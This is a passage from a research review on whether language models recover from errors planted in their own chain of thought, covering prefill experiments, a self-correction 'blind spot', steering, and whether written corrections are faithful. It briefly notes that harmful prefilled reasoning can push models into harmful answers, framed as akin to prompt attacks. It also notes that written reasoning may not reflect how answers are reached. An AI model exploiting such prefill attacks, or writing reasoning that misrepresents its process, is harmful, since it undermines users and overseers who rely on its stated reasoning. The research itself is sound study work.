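Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave models a much harder start. They prefilled the chain of thought from its very first words, before the model had done any reasoning of its own. Their main tests used R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The prefilled text was one of four kinds:

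- **Uninformative:** stock phrases such as "let me check that", with no content about the problem.
- **Irrelevant:** reasoning about a different question altogether.
- **Misdirecting:** reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, for example finding *p*(6) when the question asks for *p*(8).
- **Incorrect:** an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer, written by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model.

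The researchers first asked the models to judge these texts, for instance whether the reasoning had solved the given question or another one. The large models recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly. They were much worse at rejecting incorrect reasoning than at solving the same questions or accepting correct reasoning, so they may lean towards approving text that is about the right question.

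Recognising a bad text did little to help the models recover from one. Without any prefill, each model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on average. Every kind of prefill lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Irrelevant reasoning, incorrect reasoning and full-length misdirecting reasoning lowered it the most.

Larger models did not recover better than smaller ones. When the researchers planted only the first tenth of an irrelevant reasoning chain, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Scores in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, also stayed flat or fell as model size increased. When the user asked something harmless but the prefill was a harmful request with a short justification for answering it, the smallest model in each family was the least likely to produce a harmful answer.

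The researchers read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant openings. In 28 of them, the model continued in the manner of the irrelevant text. Yet 29 of the 30 contained at least one self-check, so a count of self-checks would hardly have separated the failures from the successes. The model had re-examined a step within the wrong problem without checking whether it was the right problem. In 16 of 30 successful cases, a self-check led back to the user's question. In nine more, the model returned to the question only after its chain of thought had ended, while writing its response. The last five were lucky guesses.

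Telling the models to look out for mistakes in earlier thoughts changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the prefill raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect reasoning and full-length misdirecting reasoning, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Von Recum and colleagues found a far smaller effect of "Wait" on wrong reasoning, perhaps because their models had so little accuracy to regain. A phrase of this kind can therefore cause recoveries, but it may have worked simply by keeping the model from stopping at the final answer that a complete wrong chain already contains. Another phrase that reopened the problem might have done as well. Even with the added phrase, accuracy after incorrect or full-length misdirecting reasoning was at most about half of what the models achieved from scratch.

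*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* found that models without reasoning training turned away from wrong paths when expressions of uncertainty were inserted, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error had been located for them.

### A changed conclusion

A very small alteration can mislead a model if it changes the result. *Process or Result?* (2025) took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written and changed a digit in the final result, leaving the earlier steps correct. The researchers then pasted the text into the prompt and described it as the model's previous thought. Models tended to adopt the altered result even though the correct steps contradicted it. They resisted larger changes better, as did the models that Yee and colleagues tested.

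The test set was very small, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. The test also differs from planting a wrong step in the middle of a chain, where the model must go on calculating and may run into a contradiction. Here the reasoning already ends in an answer, which the model can just repeat.

### Different kinds of damage

*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared how five kinds of alteration affected 13 models. Each model was given part of the supplied solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, either intact or altered, and had to complete it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the intact to the altered version.

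| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False calculation | −18 | −58 | −7 | +1 |
| Changed units | −9 | −33 | −8 | −2 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | −3 | −7 | 0 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0 | −6 | 0 | +1 |

Replacing a correct result with a false calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, did by far the most damage to small models. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters lost 56 points, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion lost 35. A false equation attributed to the problem's author did much less damage, probably in part because the researchers left the correct equation just before it. Many of these false equations were also absurd, such as one giving three quarters of 4,000 as −8,528.

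The result for units is harder to interpret. The paper's abstract reports a loss of 20–30% even for the largest models, but its table shows losses of only 1 to 8 points for them. Some of those losses may not reflect mistakes, because many of the questions ask how long something takes without specifying a unit, and the altered step was usually still correct. In one example, the altered solution correctly converts 3 hours into 10,800 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called this figure incorrect, recalculated the time as 180 minutes and got the expected answer. The researchers present this as error correction, but the model raised a false alarm about a correct figure and then solved the problem.

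Irrelevant additions were harmless here because, in the researchers' examples, they surround a complete correct solution, so the model only has to report the answer already there. Von Recum and colleagues instead inserted a Wikipedia paragraph in the middle of unfinished reasoning, so the model still had to finish the solution.

### Why the results differ

Von Recum and colleagues found much more recovery than Yang and colleagues, and the choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both tested the R1-Distill models with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These four models still scored between 90 and 95 when von Recum and colleagues put an unrelated opening 10% of the way into the chain. Yang and colleagues put unrelated reasoning at the very start, which was among the most harmful changes they tried.

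The choice of problems cannot be the whole explanation either. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, and Yang and colleagues applied no such filter. But a model that solves over 70% of the questions and then loses most of that accuracy when an error is planted must be failing on many it could have solved. The filter may still have helped, since a model can more easily redo a calculation it finds easy. Jia and Mu found that task difficulty affects how much a model relies on its written steps.

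It also seems to matter little which model wrote the reasoning. In a further experiment, von Recum and colleagues had one model start a chain, edited it 30% of the way through, and had another model continue it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when continuing the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains and in 99.3% when continuing its own. The smaller model recovered in 67.1% of cases with QwQ-32B's chains and in 65.3% with its own. All these chains came from successful solutions, though, so the result covers only reasoning that had been heading towards the right answer.

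The amount of bad text probably matters more. Von Recum and colleagues inserted one unrelated sentence, while a tenth of a long chain can run to several paragraphs. Yang and colleagues varied the length of their misdirecting text, and the full version did much more harm than the first tenth. But the full version also contained a final answer, so the extra harm may have come from the length, the answer, or both. The altered digits in *Process or Result?* suggest that a conclusion can mislead a model without a long wrong argument behind it, but those digits were in the prompt, not in the model's own unfinished turn.

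The smallest model in *Fragile Thoughts*, with 3 billion parameters, lost 58 points to false calculations on easy problems, while the reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 82 on competition problems after an early wrong step. Reasoning training may explain the difference, but the tests differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show that. The reasoning model was continuing its own chain on problems it was known to be able to solve, while the *Fragile Thoughts* model was given a solution written by someone else.

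Von Recum and colleagues consider starting a model's reasoning with text it didn't write less realistic than planting an error in its own reasoning, and closer to an attack through the prompt. Yang and colleagues count such attacks as part of the concern, because models that search the web or run code while reasoning can take in harmful text. It is still unclear how much a model's own earlier reasoning protects it from a planted error. Models recover better from late errors, which could reflect such protection, but a late error also leaves less of the problem to solve. An experimenter could test this by inserting the same wrong passage either at the very start of the reasoning or after several correct steps by the model, then comparing recovery on the same problems.

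## Does it matter whether the error appears as the model's words or the user's?

Where the error appears matters a great deal for models without reasoning training. Tsui planted the same errors in the model's own turn and in the user's message, and these models corrected far more of them in the user's message. Reasoning models mostly corrected about the same number in both places.

### The paired test

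Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 is and the planted sentence is "The answer is 3". Tsui calls the error internal when the model continues from it in its own turn, and external when it is in the user's message and the model replies in a new turn. Accuracy is the share of cases where the model still gets the right answer. The blind spot is the proportion of external accuracy that the model loses when the error moves into its own turn:

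blind spot = 1 − (internal accuracy ÷ external accuracy)

For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B corrected 90.6% of the simplest errors in the user's message and 46.2% in its own turn, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. A blind spot of zero means the model corrects errors at the same rate in both places, and a negative value means it corrects more of them in its own turn.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the model corrected external errors in the first place. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 18.1% of external errors and 2.0% of internal ones. That is a blind spot of 89% but a drop of only 16 percentage points. The 49% blind spot in the first example is a drop of 44 points.

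SCLI5 is the easiest of the benchmark's three datasets. Its tasks are to name the number or letter next to a given one, or to pick the larger or smaller of two numbers. GSM8K-SC contains grade-school word problems, and PRM800K-SC contains harder math problems.

In the main experiment, Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. The table shows their average accuracy. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

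| Dataset | Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Calculated from the averages in the table, it was about 45% on the simplest questions, 79% on the word problems and 68% on the hardest set. Models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the simplest errors in its own turn but only 24.0% of those in word problems, while Mistral Small corrected no more than 4.2% on any dataset.

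Each response had a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), but the limit doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Tsui raised it to 4,096 on the hardest set, DeepSeek-V3's external accuracy rose from 78% to 94%, but its internal accuracy rose only from 48% to 51%.

The gap also appears with other datasets and models. On the shuffled-object puzzles from BIG-Bench Mistake, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct corrected 93% of errors in the user's message and 13% of those in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models tested in an appendix, corrected 99.7% of the simplest errors in the user's message and 42.7% in its own turn. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 12 models that use software tools. The models reliably identified errors from the user but struggled with errors from the assistant.

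### What the pairing leaves mixed

The pairing rules out a lack of knowledge as the explanation for the gap, but moving the sentence changes who seems to have written the error, whether a new turn begins after it, and what the model has to do next. A user's message that 1 + 1 is 3 calls for a reply. If "The answer is 3" is in the model's own turn, the question already has an answer, and the most likely continuation may be the end of the turn. The model might then fail to correct the error because it stops writing, not because it trusts its own words more. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role and doesn't extend it to authorship.

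Other researchers have varied some of these factors separately. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an argument for a wrong answer after the models had answered correctly. On average, the models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time, and 55.7% of the time when told that they had written the argument in an earlier session. Labeling the argument as the model's own can therefore have an effect, but this 7-point rise is much smaller than the gaps of 41 to 70 points in Tsui's averages.

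Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model who had written a piece of code hardly changed its ratings. The code's position in the dialogue mattered more, mainly when the model had written the code itself. When the code appeared in a fresh user message, the model's ratings separated working from failing code with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 when the model rated code it had just produced in its own turn, but it was still 0.99 when the code came from another model and was placed in an earlier assistant turn. That last case resembles a planted error, except that the user then asks for a rating. So placing text in the model's turn may do little harm to the model's ability to judge it once someone asks.

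### Asking for a review in every condition

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, also asked for a review, and did so in every condition. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and then told the model to audit its work. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a calculator's output or a note labelled "memory". They counted how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong. The next table shows the results for two models on 30 arithmetic problems each, chosen because the model had not corrected the claim unprompted.

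| Where the claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B flags it | Qwen2.5-72B answers correctly | Llama-3.3-70B flags it | Llama-3.3-70B answers correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reasoning only | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| Also in a user message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Also in a tool's output | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Also in a memory note | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

Flagging rose significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 points under the most effective label. For Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised flagging by only 7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the increase.

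Chen and colleagues conclude that models fail to correct their own errors largely because of the role label, but their control experiments on Qwen2.5-72B support a weaker claim. Marking off the erroneous statement with brackets, a "NOTE" or a meaningless tag, without any role label, raised the flagging rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached only 30%. For this model, the system role therefore added nothing beyond the effect of a visible boundary, and most of the "memory" message's advantage came from the word itself.

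The share of right answers did not change significantly under any label, so the main experiment is more about whether models point out errors than whether they recover from them. It therefore can't explain Tsui's gap, which is in right answers. But it does suggest how much asking for a review helps. With the error only in its own reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B answered 70% of these problems correctly, compared with 27.5% of Tsui's word problems, where nobody asked for a review. The comparison is loose because Chen and colleagues added the false claim to otherwise intact reasoning, and that reasoning may have helped the model find the right answer.

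Another of their results points the other way. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved, the model adopted a wrong claim in its final answer 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from any outside source. This is hard to reconcile with the 77% of right answers in the table, though the different prompts and choice of problems may explain the discrepancy. The model's resistance to outside claims also weakened when it was instructed to treat the memory note as true and not to verify it; it then adopted the claim 70% of the time.

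### Why "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" after the internal error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would bring it from 64.5% to about 7%. Adding the word did not change what the models knew, so they were already able to correct much of what they had missed.

It is less clear whether the meaning of "Wait" matters. Tsui also tried "But" and "However", which raised accuracy on the word problems from 18% to about 60%, compared with 80% for "Wait". Tsui didn't test a neutral word, so part of the gain may come from keeping the model writing. The benchmark also can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, because every problem in it contains an error.

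Chen and colleagues regard the word "Wait" as incidental, because a user message beginning with it did no better than the same message without it. This doesn't conflict with Tsui's result, because Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own turn, while Chen and colleagues put it in a user message, which the model had to answer anyway.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" themselves. In Tsui's tests, QwQ-32B began about three quarters of its continuations on the two harder datasets with "Wait,". Reasoning models had small and sometimes negative blind spots. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, corrected 91.6% of the errors in word problems when they appeared in its own turn and 88.9% when they appeared in the user's message. The Qwen3 models allow the clearest comparison because users can switch their reasoning mode on or off. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy with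 the mode off, 79.3% with the mode off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with the mode on.

### The role of training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Counts of correction words such as "wait" support this. Ordinary instruction datasets contain few examples of writers correcting their own mistakes, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning use these words often. A model trained only on polished answers has had few examples of an assistant contradicting itself mid-turn.

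To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included errors and corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average across the three datasets. More than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting errors.

Some of the measured reduction in the blind spot came from worse performance on users' errors. External accuracy on the word problems fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which shrinks the blind spot without any gain in self-correction. But internal accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the reduction came from better self-correction. Tsui attributes a large share of the change to the corrections in the traces, but notes that even the solutions without corrections rule out wrong multiple-choice options, which is a similar exercise.

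### Steering the model towards the user's role

Tsui also compared the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when the error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's turn. The activations differed in a consistent direction between the two conditions. Tsui then used steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs, to push the models towards the state they have when the error is in the user's message, without changing the text.

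On the word problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy on internal errors from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%, and the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4%, compared with 19.1% for the random direction. The random direction serves as a control because any strong disturbance might make a model reconsider. At this strength, the real direction did significantly better than the random one in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen on the simplest questions, where its blind spot was only 18% before steering.

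This is good evidence that the direction affects correction, but it accounts for only part of the gap. On the same word problems, the two models corrected 65.2% and 89.5% of external errors. The direction may also combine everything that differs between the conditions, including the change of turn. When Tsui steered Llama more strongly, it sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if replying to a message.

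"Wait" seems to work differently. It produced large gains even though it moved the activations along this direction by less than a tenth of the weakest steering dose.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a model's internal state. They represent each step of generation by a matrix that describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over the whole text. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If ρ is above 1, some small changes grow when the product is applied repeatedly, and if it is below 1, they all eventually die out.

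Their central theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. A second theorem concerns words such as "Wait". It defines κ as the size of the change that the word makes to the model's state, relative to the state itself, and holds that the word triggers correction if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The proof of the first theorem assumes much of what it should explain. It treats an external error as fixed text and an internal error as a disturbance in the model's state, but in Tsui's test the experimenter inserted both as fixed text. It also assumes that a model can correct an error whose influence dies out, but this might equally mean that the model ignores the error. The setup is also questionable because it adds each token's state to the previous token's. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind these language models, such additions happen between layers at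 the same token, and later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention.

The proof of the second theorem has a plain mistake. The calculation shows that κ must be *below* the threshold for ρ to stay under 1, but the conclusion reverses the inequality. The second theorem also doesn't fit the first. To account for the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, and estimate κ at 0.243. But at ρ = 0.95, their first theorem predicts no blind spot for the word to remove. It predicts one only at ρ ≥ 1, where the threshold is zero or negative and any word would pass, and Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous there.

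The experiments give the theory little support. The reported ρ is above 1 for two text models without reasoning training, which have blind spots of 62% and 64%, and below 1 for two with such training, which have blind spots of 7% and 10%. Almost any difference between the two kinds of model could explain this pattern. The other cases are image and video generators, where it is unclear what would count as an error in the user's message. The reported prediction error of 3.2% comes from fitting a line to the data, since the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size.

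The reported averages are also inconsistent. The four text models' blind spots average about 36%, but the main results table, which supposedly covers the same four models, lists 64.5% for uncorrected output, exactly Tsui's average for 14 other models. Tsui's fine-tuning results also count against the conclusion that reinforcement learning is necessary, because supervised training on examples of correction removed most of the blind spot.

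### What the 64.5% measures

The 64.5% applies to planted errors, many of them in problems that the models could solve. A model's own errors tend to occur on problems beyond its ability, so moving them to the user's message should help less. Tsui tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using errors they had made themselves. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Each percentage is based on 76 to 274 errors, and some are barely distinguishable from zero.

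Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, because the model may also miss errors it could correct. On one of the sources, the share rose slightly, to between 10.5% and 12.5%, after Tsui removed the olympiad-level problems. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

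The blind spot seems to suggest a remedy, which is to show a model its own work as outside input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) does this by moving the review to a new session. It hypothesises that this removes the trigger for the blind spot, but does not measure the blind spot directly. If Tsui's small models are typical, changing the role in which a model sees its own errors would by itself help it catch only a modest share of them.

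## When the final answer is still right, did the model correct the error or ignore it?

A model can reach the right final answer with or without mentioning the planted error, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model corrected the error or ignored it. In an example from Jia and Mu, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the model correctly writes that she has 8. The experimenter changes the step so that she buys 7 and has 12, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue.

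| Outcome | The model continues | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated correction | "Wait, she buys 3, not 7, so she has 8." | 8 |
| Silent recovery | "So she has 8 apples." | 8 |
| Error propagation | "So she has 12 apples." | 12 |

Final-answer accuracy counts both answers of 8 as successes. A model that never mentioned a planted error could score 100%, and that score would not be evidence that its written checks work.

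In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored seven models only on their final answers and concluded that models can detect and recover from errors in their own reasoning. They told the grading model to ignore mistakes in the reasoning. In some of their examples, a model does point out the error. In another, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex 498, and the problem asks for their combined weight. The altered text has a minus sign between the two numbers, and Gemma 2 27B completes it with "= 623 pounds". The answer is right, but the equation is false and the model never corrects it. Silver and colleagues don't report how often models corrected the error and how often they ignored it. Tsui's accuracy figures also combine the two.

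### Outcomes on three benchmarks

Jia and Mu counted the three outcomes separately. They started from 7,691 correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open-weight Google model without reasoning training. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles in logic, language and arithmetic). Two of their seven kinds of edit change a number or an operator, and the other five make a false claim in words. They made edits at three positions and collected 21,238 continuations.

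| Benchmark | Accuracy without edits | Silent recovery | Stated correction | Error propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the benchmark was for the model, the more often it followed the planted error. Jia and Mu call the written reasoning "decorative" on easy problems, where the model can reach the answer without it, and "load-bearing" on hard ones.

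The GSM8K row is hard to reconcile with the results of Silver and colleagues. Their Gemma 2 27B, a larger model from the same family, solved 91% of GSM8K problems normally but only 12% after an edit to its own solution. In Jia and Mu's test, the smaller Gemma still reached the right answer 96% of the time. Silver and colleagues asked for edits that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, whereas Jia and Mu report no check that their edits would. Most of Jia and Mu's GSM8K edits swapped an operator. If a swap turned "5 + 3 = 8" into "5 − 3 = 8", the model could copy the correct total without having to correct anything. Changed numbers propagated more often than swapped operators, but still in only 8.6% of cases, so harmless swaps explain at most part of the difference.

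### Difficulty or the kind of edit?

In the original experiment, GSM8K received only edits to numbers and operators, and the other benchmarks received only verbal edits, so the differences between benchmarks could have come from the type of edit. To separate the effects of edit type and benchmark, Jia and Mu added false verbal claims to GSM8K solutions and changed numbers and operators in some of the harder problems. The clearest comparison is with multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The table gives the rate of error propagation.

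| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation was higher on the harder task for both kinds of edit. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations, in which difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%.

That split overstates the effect of difficulty. On multistep arithmetic, the kind of edit made a difference of 46 percentage points, while difficulty made a difference of only 12 points for verbal edits. The statistical model treats multistep arithmetic as the highest level of difficulty but includes only number and operator edits at that level, so its estimate for difficulty includes part of the effect of the edit. On two other tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, number and operator edits propagated slightly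 less than verbal ones. Jia and Mu suggest that such edits do the most damage where the AI model has to calculate with them.

The comparison within MMLU is better evidence that difficulty matters, because the question format and the kinds of edit are the same for every subject. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma normally answered 93% of questions correctly, to 53.7% in global facts. In college mathematics, where Gemma normally answered only 36% correctly, propagation was 52%.

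The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the program that extracted the model's answers sometimes mistook a stray letter "A" for the final answer. In a small random sample, people found propagation in 6 of 25 continuations from this benchmark, although 11 were originally labeled that way. They found it in 4 of 27 from MMLU, so the sample is too small to confirm that the two benchmarks differ.

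### A model with reasoning training

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on two more models. These are the rates of error propagation:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only model tested that had reasoning training, rarely followed the errors, even though it solved just 20% of the BIG-Bench Hard problems without interference. This fits the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found in similar models. But Jia and Mu planted the errors in the numbered solution that the model writes after its chain of thought. Unless they removed the chain of thought, the model could look up the answer it had already worked out there.

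When the planted sentence in a GSM8K solution asserted a wrong final answer, Llama wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases, apparently treating the problem as finished. Jia and Mu counted these cases as propagation but left them out of their main comparisons. The result supports one possible explanation of the blind spot Tsui reported, which is that a model may leave an error in its own turn uncorrected because it stops writing.

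### Where a correction begins

The split between stated corrections and silent recoveries depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu used four versions of the instructions to have their judge, Claude Haiku, relabel the same 15,336 continuations in which the error did not propagate. The share labeled as silent recoveries ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

In a typical disputed case, the planted step claims that "not(True)" evaluates to True. The model continues with "False and False = False", using the right value without mentioning the claim. The judge's usual instructions count the right calculation as an implicit correction. A stricter version requires the model to show that it noticed the error.

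Two annotators with a written definition independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. They counted a correction as stated only if the model showed some sign of having seen the error, such as rejecting the option that the planted step favoured. By that standard, 86 of the 119 continuations originally labelled as stated corrections were silent recoveries. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the error rate over the whole dataset may be lower. Labels produced with the instructions behind the 89.2% figure matched the annotators' labels best, in 84% of cases versus 63% with the usual instructions. Under those stricter instructions, stated corrections would fall from the reported 27% of all continuations to about 8%.

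The number of propagated errors stayed the same throughout, but only because the judge never relabelled those cases. The human labels are better evidence that this count is reliable, because the two annotators agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated, and their verdicts matched the original labels 96% of the time.

Results in a related test also depended on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined 10,276 cases where a hint had led a reasoning model to a wrong answer, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Three automated scoring methods gave acknowledgment rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under one method and seventh under another.

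*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* compares the conclusion of the chain of thought with the final answer and counts a recovery as hidden if only the final answer is right. This is easier to score than having a judge look for acknowledgements of the error, but it counts a recovery as an explicit correction whenever the chain returns to the right number before its conclusion, even if it never acknowledges the error.

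These results weaken several published claims. Jia and Mu report that the reasoning-trained model corrected itself in writing more often than Gemma (46% versus 36% on MMLU), but both figures come from the judge's usual instructions, and the annotators checked only Gemma's text. The claim by Silver and colleagues that models detect their errors is also uncertain, although their count of right answers is unaffected. Rates of stated correction can't be compared across papers unless the papers define it the same way. Claims about how often errors propagate are more reliable.

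### What makes a model mention the error

Yee and colleagues had already separated the two kinds of recovery in 2024, using models that are now old. They could not build an accurate automated labeller, so three students labelled the recoveries by hand. A recovery counted as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or gave the correct value straight after the error. It counted as unfaithful if the right answer appeared with no visible steps leading to it, or after incoherent text. Under these rules, "So she has 8 apples", written straight after the false total, would be faithful, but Jia and Mu count it as a silent recovery.

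The researchers then tested whether three changes affected both kinds of recovery in the same way. They made the error larger, replaced ten characters in the preceding text with random ones, or asked the model to notice and fix any mistakes. The table shows the results on GSM8K as shares of all responses before and after each change.

| Change | Model | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
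| Number off by 101 instead of 1 | GPT-4 | 51% → 81% | 28% → 17% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 2% | 65% → 88% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 3% → 7% | 29% → 72% |
| Random characters in the text | GPT-4 | 52% → 69% | 27% → 14% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 1% | 66% → 97% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 1% → 1% | 41% → 52% |
| Request to fix mistakes | GPT-4 | 52% → 65% | 27% → 15% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 16% | 66% → 61% |
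| | Llama 3 70B | 1% → 4% | 41% → 38% |

Checking only the final answers would have missed most of this. Random characters raised Claude's recovery rate from 70% to 99%, but almost none of its recoveries were visible in the text. Asking GPT-4 and Llama to fix mistakes raised their total recovery by about one percentage point or less, but they corrected more of the errors openly.

Evidence of the correct value also helped, at least for GPT-4. Across four sets of problems, the model recovered faithfully from 58–73% of errors when the correct number had appeared earlier, but from 13–25% when the text repeated the wrong result. Unfaithful recoveries followed no consistent pattern.

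Yee and colleagues conclude that distinct mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. Their results also fit a single process that finds the right answer and a separate tendency to write about the error. A request to fix mistakes could strengthen that tendency without changing how the model finds the answer.

Error size may not always matter. In Jia and Mu's tests on multistep arithmetic, errors propagated 68% of the time when a number was increased by 1 and 66% of the time when it was doubled. However, an error of 101 in a problem about a few apples is much easier to notice than either of these.

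### Ignored, or noticed without comment?

A silent recovery could mean that the planted step had no influence on the model, or that the model detected the error and worked around it. Jia and Mu trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the outcome from Gemma's activations near the planted step. The best probe distinguished silent recoveries from other outcomes with 79% accuracy, 12 percentage points better than always guessing "silent". On a small set of human labels, the advantage was only 6 points.

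The score again depended on the labels. A probe for all three outcomes scored 99.9% with labels from the original keyword rule and 75% with the judge's labels. The keyword labels had largely matched the kind of edit, so the first probe could score well by recognising the kind of edit.

Jia and Mu also steered Gemma along the direction that the probe associated with error propagation. Over 11,556 continuations, this changed the outcomes no more than random directions did. A stronger version with eight directions turned 14 of 57 propagated errors into right answers, but the paper doesn't compare it with random directions. Tsui found that steering can affect correction when the direction is based on whose turn contains the error. The failure may therefore be specific to the directions that Jia and Mu chose. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that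 a probe separated right from wrong solutions, but asking the model to revise the solutions it flagged lowered accuracy.

Stated corrections can also be misleading. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) planted wrong digits while the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B was adding three-digit numbers. People labelled 73% of a sample of 60 continuations as open corrections, such as "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212". The model may have rechecked the sum, or it may already have had the final total and written the correction to make the text fit, and the wording doesn't show which.

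Kang and colleagues then tested whether planting an error changes how the model uses its reasoning. They manipulated attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. At one step of the addition, the model used the altered number in its next sum only 21% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use attention patterns recorded on unaltered problems, it used the altered number 73% of the time. With patterns from other altered problems, it did so 15% of the time, so forcing alone did not cause the increase.

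The model had apparently shifted its attention away from the wrong number. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and the task was simple addition. Still, Jia and Mu infer from silent recoveries that the written reasoning did not determine the answer, and this result undermines that inference because GPT-OSS-20B might have relied on the same step if its number had been right.

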